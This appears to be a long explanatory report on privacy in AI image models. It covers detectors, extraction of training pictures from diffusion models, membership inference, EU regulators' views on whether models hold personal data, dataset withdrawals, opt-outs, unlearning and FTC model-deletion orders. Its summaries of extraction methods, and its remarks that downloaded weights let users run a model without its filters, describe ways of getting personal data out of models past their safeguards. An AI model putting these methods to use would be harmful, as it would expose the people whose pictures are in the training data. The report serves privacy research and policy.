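The 95 percent detector saves about 94 percent of the work. But about five in six of the pictures it flags are harmless, so an archive that withheld every flagged picture without checking would needlessly hide 49,500 photographs. The 500 sensitive pictures it misses would go online unreviewed. Staff could check a random sample of the unflagged pictures to estimate how many sensitive ones it misses.

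The mistakes also won't be evenly spread. *Unlocking digital archives* warns that flaws in training data can lead software to make wrong decisions. A detector trained on modern photographs might flag a dancer in ceremonial dress as nudity and pass a formal portrait of a clothed prisoner. The portrait doesn't show that a soldier forced the prisoner to sit for it, so the archivist needs the photographer's notes or someone from the community who knows the story.

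If an archive sends its pictures to an outside company for this check, the company may be free to train AI on the pictures the archive was trying to protect, unless their contract contains something like Virginia's clause for suppliers.

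## Whether a trained model still holds a person's picture

A company that has trained a model on an archive's photographs can delete the files and keep the model. What the people in the photographs can still demand depends partly on what the model has retained. Experiments on image generators suggest that a model stores some of the pictures it was trained on. For most pictures, the experiments support the claim by defenders of training that a model learns general patterns and doesn't store the pictures themselves.

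### How an image generator learns

Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe the training. (Other researchers usually cite this paper under the name of Nicholas Carlini, one of the team.)

1. The software takes a training picture, picks a noise level at random and adds that much random speckle.
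2. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and usually the caption, and guesses what noise the software added.
3. The software adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the guess.

To generate a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt.

The noisy picture is √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise, where *a* is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for pure noise. If *a* is 0.64, a pixel's value is 0.5 and its noise is −1, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. A network that hasn't memorised the picture has to estimate the noise from the surrounding pixels and from similar pictures. A network that has memorised the pixel's value of 0.5 can calculate the noise exactly, as (−0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = −1, so memorising a picture is one way to get a low error on it.

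A network can't memorise every picture it learns from. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million pictures, or fewer than six weights per picture, while a single picture at its working size consists of 786,432 numbers. The model has to use most of its capacity for patterns that help with many pictures, such as how light falls on a cheek. Memorising a particular picture is useful mainly if it appears many times in the training set, or if it is so unusual that patterns from other pictures don't help.

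### Copies, likenesses and traces

People use the word "memorised" for three different findings:

| Finding | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces a near-copy of a training picture | The picture was in the training set and the model retained it | How many other pictures it retained |
| The model draws a real person's face when given their name | The model has linked the name to the face | Which pictures it learned the face from |
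| The model seems more familiar with a picture than with others | The picture was probably in the training set, if the test is reliable | Whether anybody can get the picture out |

### Recovering pictures from Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues looked for near-copies of training pictures in Stable Diffusion's output. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find pictures that appeared many times in the training set with little or no change. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated because these were the most likely to be memorised. They then gave the generator each picture's caption 500 times, which produced 175 million images.

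An image generator normally produces a different image each time it runs on the same caption. The researchers therefore looked for captions that produced at least ten nearly identical images, and compared those images with the training pictures. They measured the typical difference between corresponding pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. They found 94 copies this way, and checking the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye raised the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried.

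In 58 percent of the recovered pictures, the main subject was a recognisable person. One was a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, who was alive at the time. Her name alone, typed as a prompt, produced a nearly identical portrait. The difference was 0.031, not much more than the 0.02 or so that comes from saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG. (The original was her Wikipedia picture, and the researchers printed only pictures of public figures.)

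The figure of one in 3,200 doesn't apply to all 160 million training pictures, because the researchers picked those most likely to be memorised. Most of the copies came from pictures that appeared at least 100 times. A picture of a child that a crawler collected once from Jordan's portfolio is much less likely to be recoverable. But the count of 109 copies is a minimum, since the researchers tried only a small share of the captions.

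Nasr and colleagues also recovered training pictures from Imagen, a larger model than Stable Diffusion that Google had not released. They recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and three of its 500 most unusual ones. Those three each appeared only once in the training set. The same method recovered none of Stable Diffusion's 10,000 most unusual training pictures. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

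The three unusual pictures are the most worrying result for privacy. A clinical photograph of somebody with a rare disease is also unusual, and removing duplicates from the dataset wouldn't protect it. The researchers warn that a generator trained on medical pictures would probably leak them.

### Newer generators and attempts to prevent copying

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered some training pictures from the later generators Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, with far less computing than the first experiment. Some copies were mostly intact but varied in places, so a simple pixel comparison would miss them. Even systems whose developers had removed duplicate training pictures produced such copies.

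The problem was still unsolved in 2026. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on earlier findings that particular words in a prompt trigger the copying. It proposes steering the model away from the memorised picture as it generates an image, so developers don't have to retrain it. But this leaves the weights unchanged, so someone who has downloaded the model could run it without the steering.

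Extracting a picture usually takes some outside knowledge. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier methods relied on help such as captions, access to the training set or several specially trained models. A stranger with only the weights would therefore find it hard to recover a particular picture, but an acquaintance who knows the person's name and can guess the caption would find it easier.

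### Faces that a model links to names

An image generator can learn someone's face without retaining any one photograph. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was recognisably him but differed by more than 0.3 from every training picture. They didn't count it as memorised, though they noted that such likenesses can still harm people's privacy.

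*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a test that is meant to distinguish faces an image generator has learned from faces it has invented, without a photograph of the person or access to the training data. Typing in a name isn't enough to tell, because a generator will draw a plausible face for any name, based on the sex and ethnic background the name suggests.

The researchers collected the names and photographs of 1,269 people with English Wikipedia articles, from film stars to people who are rarely looked up. They paired each name with a similar-looking invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Each model generated four pictures for every name, and software computed a face template from each picture.

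The main measure is *dispersion*, which shows how much the four faces differ. It is 0 if their templates are identical and 0.75 if they have nothing in common. Invented names averaged 0.58 on one of the models, and a learned face should score lower because it comes out much the same each time. A second measure compares each name's average face with those of all the other names, since unfamiliar names tend to produce the same few stock faces.

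The researchers tested four downloadable models released in 2023 and 2024. The first two columns of figures show how often the test correctly distinguished real names from invented ones; guessing would be right half the time. The last column shows how much of the variation in likeness to the real photographs the test could predict.

| Model | All names | More famous half | Variation in likeness predicted |
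|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 79% | 90% | 58% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 72% | 78% | 44% |
| Flux1-Dev | 75% | 83% | 35% |
| Flux1-Schnell | 75% | 79% | 33% |

The test does worse on all names partly because the models probably never learned the more obscure faces. For the least famous tenth of people, it can barely distinguish real names from invented ones. This suggests that an ordinary person's name would usually produce a stranger's face. But everyone in the collection is prominent enough to have a Wikipedia article, so the study didn't test ordinary people directly.

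The models also differ in how many people's faces they can reproduce. When prompted for the actress Casey Wilson, the two SDXL models generated faces fairly similar to her photograph, while the Flux models generated generic ones. Users have speculated that Flux's developers removed names from the training captions, but nobody has confirmed this. The study doesn't cover the newest commercial generators, although its method would work on them because it needs only their output.

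Alper and colleagues advise against treating the test as conclusive for any one name. The test also relies on face recognition software, which works less well for some groups. When people rated how closely the SDXL-Base faces resembled the real ones, their ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.74 for white faces, 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces.

### Testing whether a picture was in the training set

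*Membership inference* means trying to find out whether a model was trained on a given picture. Most methods look for signs that it was, such as an unusually small error when the model removes noise from the picture. Nasr and colleagues tried this on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. Their test recognised 71 percent of the training pictures and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. It needed access to the inside of the model and 16 comparison models, each trained on a random half of the dataset. Few outsiders could afford to train comparison models for a commercial generator, since training even one large model can cost millions of dollars.

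A test that flags 71% of the pictures used in training and about 1% of other pictures would still be weak evidence about any one picture. Suppose a developer used 100 of 10,000 photographs. The test would correctly flag 71 of those 100, but it would also flag about 99 of the 9,900 that the developer never used, so more than half the flagged pictures would be false alarms.

Tests on large generators are less accurate. The method in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) improved on earlier ones but was noticeably less effective on Stable Diffusion than on a smaller type of model. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reports a score of 66 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which means that the test would pick out the training picture from a pair containing one training picture and one other picture about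 two times in three.

It is also hard to measure how often these tests are wrong. The 2025 study took its training pictures from a LAION collection and its other pictures from COCO, so its test may partly have detected which collection a picture came from. A fair check of the error rate needs comparable pictures that the developer certainly didn't use, and outsiders seldom have them. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* by Zhang and colleagues.

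For the families suing Meta over Facebook and Instagram pictures, a near-copy of a family photograph would be strong evidence that Meta trained on it, but a membership score probably wouldn't be. Testing a whole collection at once is more promising, because weak signals from thousands of pictures can add up. The 2026 study also includes such a test. This method could suit a photographer or an archive better than somebody who appears in a single picture.

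### Voice models

None of these experiments used speech, so their figures can't be applied to voice models. Some developers *fine-tune* a voice model (train it further) on one person's recordings until it sounds like that person. The EDPB says such a model necessarily contains information about the speaker. If Lovo made its clones of Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage this way, the models would contain personal data about them.

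Other systems imitate a voice from a short sample that the user supplies. A close imitation then does not show that the person's voice was in the training set, because the information came from the sample. Reproducing a particular recording, with the same words, pauses and background noise, would be much better evidence.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself always free of personal data. In December 2024 the EDPB answered that it depends on the model. A model designed to give out information about people in its training data, such as the voice clone, is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if both of these risks are insignificant for every data subject:

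- Somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set from the model itself.
- Somebody obtains such data from the model's output, intentionally or by accident.

Regulators apply the same test to trained models as to datasets, which is whether someone could identify a person by means "reasonably likely" to be used. The EDPB doesn't accept that data become anonymous merely because the model stores them as weights. Information can relate to a person even if it is inaccurate or only a machine can read it.

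Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably fail this test, since anyone could type in Lotz's name and get her portrait. A generator can also fail without reproducing any training picture, because a recognisable face generated from a real name is information about that person. The NAMESAKES results are therefore evidence that the SDXL models fail too. A model could fail because of a few celebrities, so failing doesn't mean that it holds every picture it learned from.

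The developer has to show that its model is anonymous. The EDPB wants regulators to examine how the developer chose and filtered its data, how it trained the model and which attacks it tested the model against. Passing a test shows resistance only to that kind of attack. A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees use. Output filters can make it harder to get personal data by asking the model for it, but they may do nothing to stop somebody who has the weights.

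Running a model that isn't anonymous can mean using personal data, which requires a legal ground. A company that adopts someone else's model must also check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous and running it involves no other personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, even if the training was unlawful. The company in Lyon could therefore have collected its pictures unlawfully and still be free to run the finished generator, though a regulator could penalise it for the collection.

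### The Hamburg regulator's contrary view

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection regulator, the HmbBfDI, had taken a different view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), arguing that language models store no personal data. On this view, people could demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model inside it. Unlawful training wouldn't affect whether using the model was lawful.

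The argument is based on how language models process text. Software splits the text into fragments called *tokens*, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. According to the HmbBfDI, neither the fragments nor these relationships refer to a particular person, unlike a library card number, which is meant to identify someone. Denmark's regulator had similarly compared a model to a statistical report.

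The HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted personal data from language models, but doubted that this proved the models store that data, because a model might produce a true statement by coincidence. Extraction also takes expertise and money, and checking the result requires the training data, so the effort could be disproportionate or even illegal.

The paper covers only language models, but the same reasoning could apply to image generators, whose weights don't look like pictures either. The Lotz portrait is strong evidence against that reasoning. The copy is too close to the original photograph to be a coincidence, so the weights must contain enough information to rebuild it. The argument about effort is better, since finding 109 copies took 175 million generated images. But once someone knows that a prompt works, repeating it takes almost no effort, and Lotz could recognise her own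 portrait without access to the training data.

The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch makes a similar objection about language models in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025). Users can sometimes extract training data from a chatbot just by asking who somebody is, Pesch points out. Pesch concludes that publicly available general-purpose models count as personal data, because somebody can probably identify at least some of the people in them. But Pesch thinks the risk depends on the product and is far lower for a tool that only transcribes voice messages.

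The HmbBfDI may have changed its mind. Pesch (2025) reports in *AI hot mess* that it abandoned its view at the Cologne court's hearing on Meta in May 2025. The report relies on two people who attended, one of them from the plaintiff's side, and the official minutes don't record what the regulator said. Five days after the hearing, the HmbBfDI told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models. The statement doesn't withdraw the 2024 paper, and it could mean only that the data have a lasting influence on the weights. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), was clearer that July, saying that AI models, especially language models, can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

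## Removing people from datasets and models

Suppose the child in Jordan's party picture, now 18, finds it in a public dataset and wants it removed. The request would have to reach five places:

1. *The original website.* Jordan deletes the picture, and anyone who later follows the dataset's link to it gets an error. Copies on other websites stay up.
2. *The list of image addresses.* The curator deletes one row, if the child can say which of several billion it is.
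3. *Downloaded copies.* The curator can ask people who already have the list or the picture to delete it, but usually doesn't know who they are. CommonPool had over two million downloads by July 2025, according to Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*
4. *Derived datasets.* Other researchers may have cropped or relabelled the picture and put it in collections of their own.
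5. *Trained models.* A model has no row to delete. The developer has to retrain it, alter its weights or block some of its output, and other people may have copies of the weights.

Removal works fairly well in the first two places because somebody controls the file. After that, it depends on whether strangers cooperate. Sony promised FHIBE's participants that they could withdraw, and archives that follow the Virginia protocol write a right to stop into their contracts. Curators who let anyone download scraped pictures usually have neither arrangement in place.

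### DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after their withdrawal

DukeMTMC is a set of videos from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that the footage dates from 2014, that the people in it had not consented, and that researchers in the United States, Europe and China could get it freely. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about ten million web pictures of some 100,000 people, made for face recognition. The makers withdrew both in 2019 after critical reports by researchers and the *Financial Times*. (Sources disagree on whether DukeMTMC came down in April or June.)

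Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced how the datasets were used afterward. They listed the papers that cite each dataset or a known derivative, sampled 20 percent of them, and checked which had used the data.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,393 | 1,404 |
| Papers in the sample | 275 | 276 |
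| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Original dataset still available elsewhere | None found | Yes |
| Derived datasets still available with the images | 2 | 5 |
| Repositories still offering trained models | None found | 20 |

If the sample is typical, researchers used DukeMTMC about 370 times and MS-Celeb-1M about 275 times in papers published the year after the withdrawals. Some of those experiments probably took place before the datasets were withdrawn. But the count also leaves out a lot of use, including anything companies did privately, because the team couldn't find every derivative and looked only at published research.

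Most of the later use came through derived datasets. In a blog post about an earlier stage of the work, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its withdrawal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, which consists of cropped pictures of the people in the footage. Researchers use it to train software that recognises the same person on different cameras. Persuading Duke to delete the original videos would not remove a student's pictures from this dataset.

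MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were both withdrawn without a clear instruction to stop using them. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not on the dataset's website, which disappeared. MS-Celeb-1M's licence disappeared with its website, so people who had copies could no longer easily check that it forbade sharing them. The licence also allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 18 repositories that offered commercial licences for models trained on the dataset.

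Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using the dataset in December 2022, compared with the 21 repositories in the earlier study. The two teams used different search methods, though, which could explain part of the drop.

Peng and colleagues recommend that curators who withdraw a dataset explain the withdrawal wherever copies remain, and that conferences require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. A conference can enforce that rule on academics who want to publish, but not on companies that have no interest in publishing.

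### How LAION withdrew and re-released LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 working links in it to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse images. For his report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel mainly compared the dataset with databases of known abuse images.

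LAION (2024) describes how it cleaned the dataset without opening the links. It used hashes, like those that replaced patients' names in the I-MED case, but computed from image files and web addresses. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images, and Thiel supplied others. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for its own dataset in 2023 and removed 2,236 matching links, many of which were probably dead.

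Human Rights Watch had also reported 399 links to pictures with children's private details. LAION says it could confirm such details in only some of them, but it removed every link that matched the list.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion links. It also gave people who still have the original list a way to clean it, by comparing it with the new one and deleting any links the new one lacks. The comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images, because LAION removed tens of millions of other links too. A curator can do little more about downloaded copies, but the method works only if the people who hold them choose to use it.

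According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements. But the cleaned list did not change models already trained on the old one, such as early versions of Stable Diffusion.

Hash matching is also less useful for ordinary family pictures than for abuse images. The hashes that LAION used change completely if a website resizes or crops the file, so removing one version leaves the others in place. Child protection organisations spend years collecting hashes of abuse images, but nobody does this for family pictures, so the 18-year-old would have to find each copy.

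### Opt-out signals on websites and in image files

Opting out before anyone collects a picture avoids most of these problems. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to bar particular crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. They can also add a tag such as "noai" to a page's code to ask developers not to train on its contents, and photographers can write a copyright notice into the image file. The company Spawning built a search tool, Have I Been Trained?, that let people look for pictures in LAION's datasets and register an objection.

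Lee and colleagues measured how often such signals accompany the pictures in CommonPool. They took random subsets of the dataset and kept the entries with English captions. In the smaller subset, 4.8 million of these pictures could still be downloaded.

The researchers looked for copyright notices in the captions, in text visible in the images, and in the metadata stored by cameras and editing software. They found that 2.6 percent of the pictures had one, which suggests about 122 million such pictures in the full dataset. Few pictures had a notice in more than one of these places, so a developer who checked only captions would miss most of them. The researchers also labelled 955 pictures by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11 percent. Automatic watermark detectors did much worse on these pictures than on a standard test set, partly because they flagged other text as watermarks.

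Two researchers read the terms of service of the 50 most common web domains, which supplied about 45 percent of the English pictures. Sixty percent of the pictures from these domains came from sites that prohibit scraping. The team also downloaded the robots.txt files, which covered about 1.1 million pictures.

| Crawler | Pictures on sites whose file names it | Share where the file bars it completely |
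|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 93% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 353,324 | 89% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 224,200 | almost 100% |
| Googlebot-Image (Google's image search) | 224,268 | 0% |

Many sites allow search engines but block AI crawlers. The script for downloading CommonPool doesn't identify itself as any of these crawlers by default, so a developer can use it to collect pictures from a site that blocks GPTBot. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so the researchers think that many sites blocked its crawler, CCBot, only after it had archived their pages. CommonPool still directs new users to those sites.

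The 60 percent figure is less certain than it looks because nearly half the pictures in that part of the study came from companies that store or deliver files for other websites. CommonPool lists the address of each image file, not the page it appeared on, so a picture stored on Amazon's servers leads to Amazon's terms rather than those of the photographer who posted it. Lee and colleagues recommend that curators also publish the page address.

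### Why a website's signal isn't the subject's

The study measures the wishes of "data owners", its term for whoever put the picture on a web page. For the party picture, that is Jordan. The child can't edit the robots.txt file, add a tag to the page or watermark the picture.

A site's wishes can differ from the child's in either direction. A site may block crawlers for commercial reasons, and a photographer may welcome scraping as free publicity while the people in the portfolio would hate it. The 60–40 split therefore doesn't measure how many people object.

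A search tool is the only one of these methods that the person shown can use directly. But they have to know that it exists, and if no caption names them, they may have to upload another picture of themselves to find the one in the dataset. Their objection then applies only to developers who agree to check for it. Lee and colleagues would prefer that developers ask first, and they criticise opt-out systems such as Spawning's because many people don't know that scraping and training take place.

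### The rights to object and to erasure

In Europe the child has rights that don't depend on the website. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, the child can object to a use based on legitimate interest, and the controller must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 17, the right to erasure, requires a controller to delete data in several cases, including when an objection succeeds, when the data was used unlawfully, and when the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground applies.

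*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from France's privacy regulator, CNIL, explains how these rights apply to AI. They cover the training dataset, and also the model unless it is anonymous. The controller has one month to respond to a request, or three if the request is complex.

A developer doesn't have to keep names just to answer such requests, and it may reply that it can't tell who is in its dataset. The child can then send a copy of the picture, which the developer may use only for the request. CNIL also describes a developer that asks for the page's URL and looks it up in an index of the pages it scraped. This would avoid searching everyone's faces to find one person, but CNIL doesn't think the GDPR requires developers to keep an index.

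Articles 17 and 19 also require a controller that has passed the picture to others to tell each of them about the deletion, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the controller published the picture, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers who are using it. CNIL recommends keeping a log of downloads and using the dataset's licence to require users to carry out later deletions. If Duke and Microsoft had kept download logs, they would at least have known whom to contact.

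When someone asks to be removed from a model, CNIL weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the developer. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for removal from a language model that correctly describes what public figures do. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another, a model built for insurers reveals details of a person's claim, and the developer must offer a solution. By this reasoning, the child would probably get the party picture deleted from the dataset but couldn't force a developer to retrain a model that never reproduces it. A patient whose clinical photograph can be extracted from a model would have a much stronger case.

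*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholars who argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining whatever the cost, because no other method has a proven guarantee. The paper also warns that developers could escape most requests by saying that they can't identify anyone inside a model. This is often true, since nobody has a reliable way to find everything a model has retained about one person, so it is hard for regulators to tell when a developer is using it as a pretext.

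### Retraining and cheaper forms of unlearning

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The surest way is to delete the examples and train again from scratch. Methods that guarantee the same result are called *exact*.

Because retraining is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to repeat only part of the training. In a method that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, the developer first divides the data into parts, then trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers. If there are 20 parts, removing one picture requires retraining only one of the 20 models.

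The savings shrink as removal requests accumulate. If *k* requests fall at random among 20 parts of the training data, each with its own model, the expected number of models to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95^*k*). Ten requests affect about eight models, and 60 affect about 19. The method also works better for image classifiers, where the separate models' outputs can be combined by vote, than for image generators. CNIL suggests retraining once for each batch of requests and using filters until then.

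*Approximate* methods start from the finished weights. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the error on the unwanted pictures. Another method fine-tunes the model on the remaining pictures in the hope of weakening the influence of the unwanted ones. Developers of image generators often target a name instead of particular pictures, changing the network so that a prompt containing the name produces somebody else's face.

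Unlearning can make a model less accurate, sometimes more for some groups than for others. It can also expose the people it is meant to protect. Grasshoff and colleagues cite attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning to identify the removed data, or even reconstruct it.

### Whether removed faces come back

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven approximate unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used each method to erase 100 celebrities, then prompted the model for portraits of them and checked the results with face recognition software. They then trained the model a little further, as a developer might with any model, on pictures of celebrities who were not among the 100 erased.

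| Method | Erased celebrities recognised after unlearning | After further training on other people |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% |
| ESD | 14% | 95% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% |

The extra pictures didn't show the erased people, so the model must have recovered their faces from what was still in its weights. Six of the seven methods had mostly cut the link between a name and a face without removing the face from the model. UCE held up well on celebrities but failed to remove violent and other unsafe content in the same study. After the researchers applied it, the model still produced such content for 65 percent of the test prompts.

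These results concern people who appeared in many training pictures and whose names the model had learned. But the model probably never learned the name of the child in the party picture, so a method that targets names would not work for that child.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that researchers seldom test whether erased material returns after further harmless training. It proposes an extra step that blocks the weight changes most likely to bring the material back. *TEA* (2026) still tests celebrity removal on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and erases ten people at most. But it corrects a flaw in such tests that lets a method score well by producing pictures with no face. After TEA removed a celebrity, at least 96.8 percent of the pictures still showed a face.

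Face analysis software can also retain traces of individual people, even if it wasn't designed to recognise them. *RULER* (2026) examined a network trained to guess gender from 4,324 pictures of 158 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The researchers measured how strongly the network's internal numbers reflected particular people, on a scale where 0.5 means no trace. Before unlearning, the people to be removed scored between 0.73 and 0.94, depending on the size of the group. Two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and fine-tuning, left most of this signal in place. A third, SCRUB, overshot when the researchers removed only a few people, which might itself make those people stand out. The experiment had only five runs per condition, too few to reach statistical significance.

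*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) comes closest to the child's request. In its scenario, a developer no longer has the training data and receives one photograph of the person who wants to be forgotten. The researchers compare the result with a model retrained without that person, which is the right standard. But their only privacy test is whether an outsider can tell that the person was in the training set. Passing it wouldn't rule out the face returning after further training.

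Even a perfect method for removing a person from a model would fix only one copy of it. Grasshoff and colleagues use the term *models in the dark* for the many, often untracked, versions that other developers build from an original. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can replace it there. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't update the copies on their computers. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama language models more than a billion times.

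### Orders to delete whole models

America's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided these technical problems by making companies delete entire models. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that the company had used customers' photographs for face recognition without proper consent and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement* lists what Everalbum had to delete:

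- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- face templates computed from the pictures of users who hadn't expressly agreed
- any face recognition models developed with users' photos or videos

Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* quotes his statement that the commission had previously let offenders keep such technology.

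In May 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting staff and contractors watch customers' private videos and using them to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. That December, the FTC made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete face pictures taken in its shops and the algorithms developed with them.

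The agency's 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its owner Match was milder. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given user data to the face recognition company Clarifai despite its privacy promises. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the proposed order forbids the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. There was no fine, and Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech* notes that the settlement didn't require Clarifai to delete anything.

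The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai confirmed deleting the photos and the models trained on them. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the company confirmed this to the FTC on 7 April 2026 and to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, on 16 April. Trahan welcomed the deletion but said that the FTC should never have settled for less.

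Clarifai wasn't accused of wrongdoing, so the FTC had less basis for an order against it than against Everalbum or Ring. The case therefore doesn't show that the FTC has given up on ordering companies to delete models. Still, the deletion was Clarifai's decision, not a requirement of the settlement, and it came about twelve years after the company received the users' pictures.

Deleting a whole model removes everyone in it, including bystanders who never complained. It is also a severe penalty if only a few pictures were improper. The FTC's cases mostly rest on a company's broken promises or unfair treatment of its customers, so it is harder for the agency to act against a scraper that never promised anything to the child whose picture it collected.

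### Output filters as a substitute

A filter blocks certain prompts or outputs without changing the model. A developer can add one in a day at little cost. CNIL accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate, as long as users can't easily get around them.

National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that a filter only hides data that remain in the weights, whereas a search engine can verifiably remove a result. This contrast is a little exaggerated, because the page stays online after a search engine drops the link. A working filter also helps people whose main worry is that strangers can generate their face. But the objection holds for models that anyone can download, because users can run the weights without the filter.

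To block pictures of the child, a filter needs the child's name or a face template, so the developer has to keep identifying data about someone who asked to be forgotten. Blocking the name would also affect everyone who shares it. If the filter matches faces, false matches would increase as the list grew, as in any face search. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a list of a million people would wrongly block about 63 percent of the invented faces a generator produces.

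CNIL therefore prefers general rules to a list of people who have objected, and warns that a list could help outsiders work out who is on it. A chatbot can follow a general rule by leaving out personal details about anyone. For an image generator, the closest equivalent is to refuse any prompt that asks for a real person by name. That would protect people without requiring them to object first, but it would also block harmless pictures of politicians. It wouldn't remove the party picture from the weights, or stop the generator from reproducing a face in response to a prompt with no name in it.
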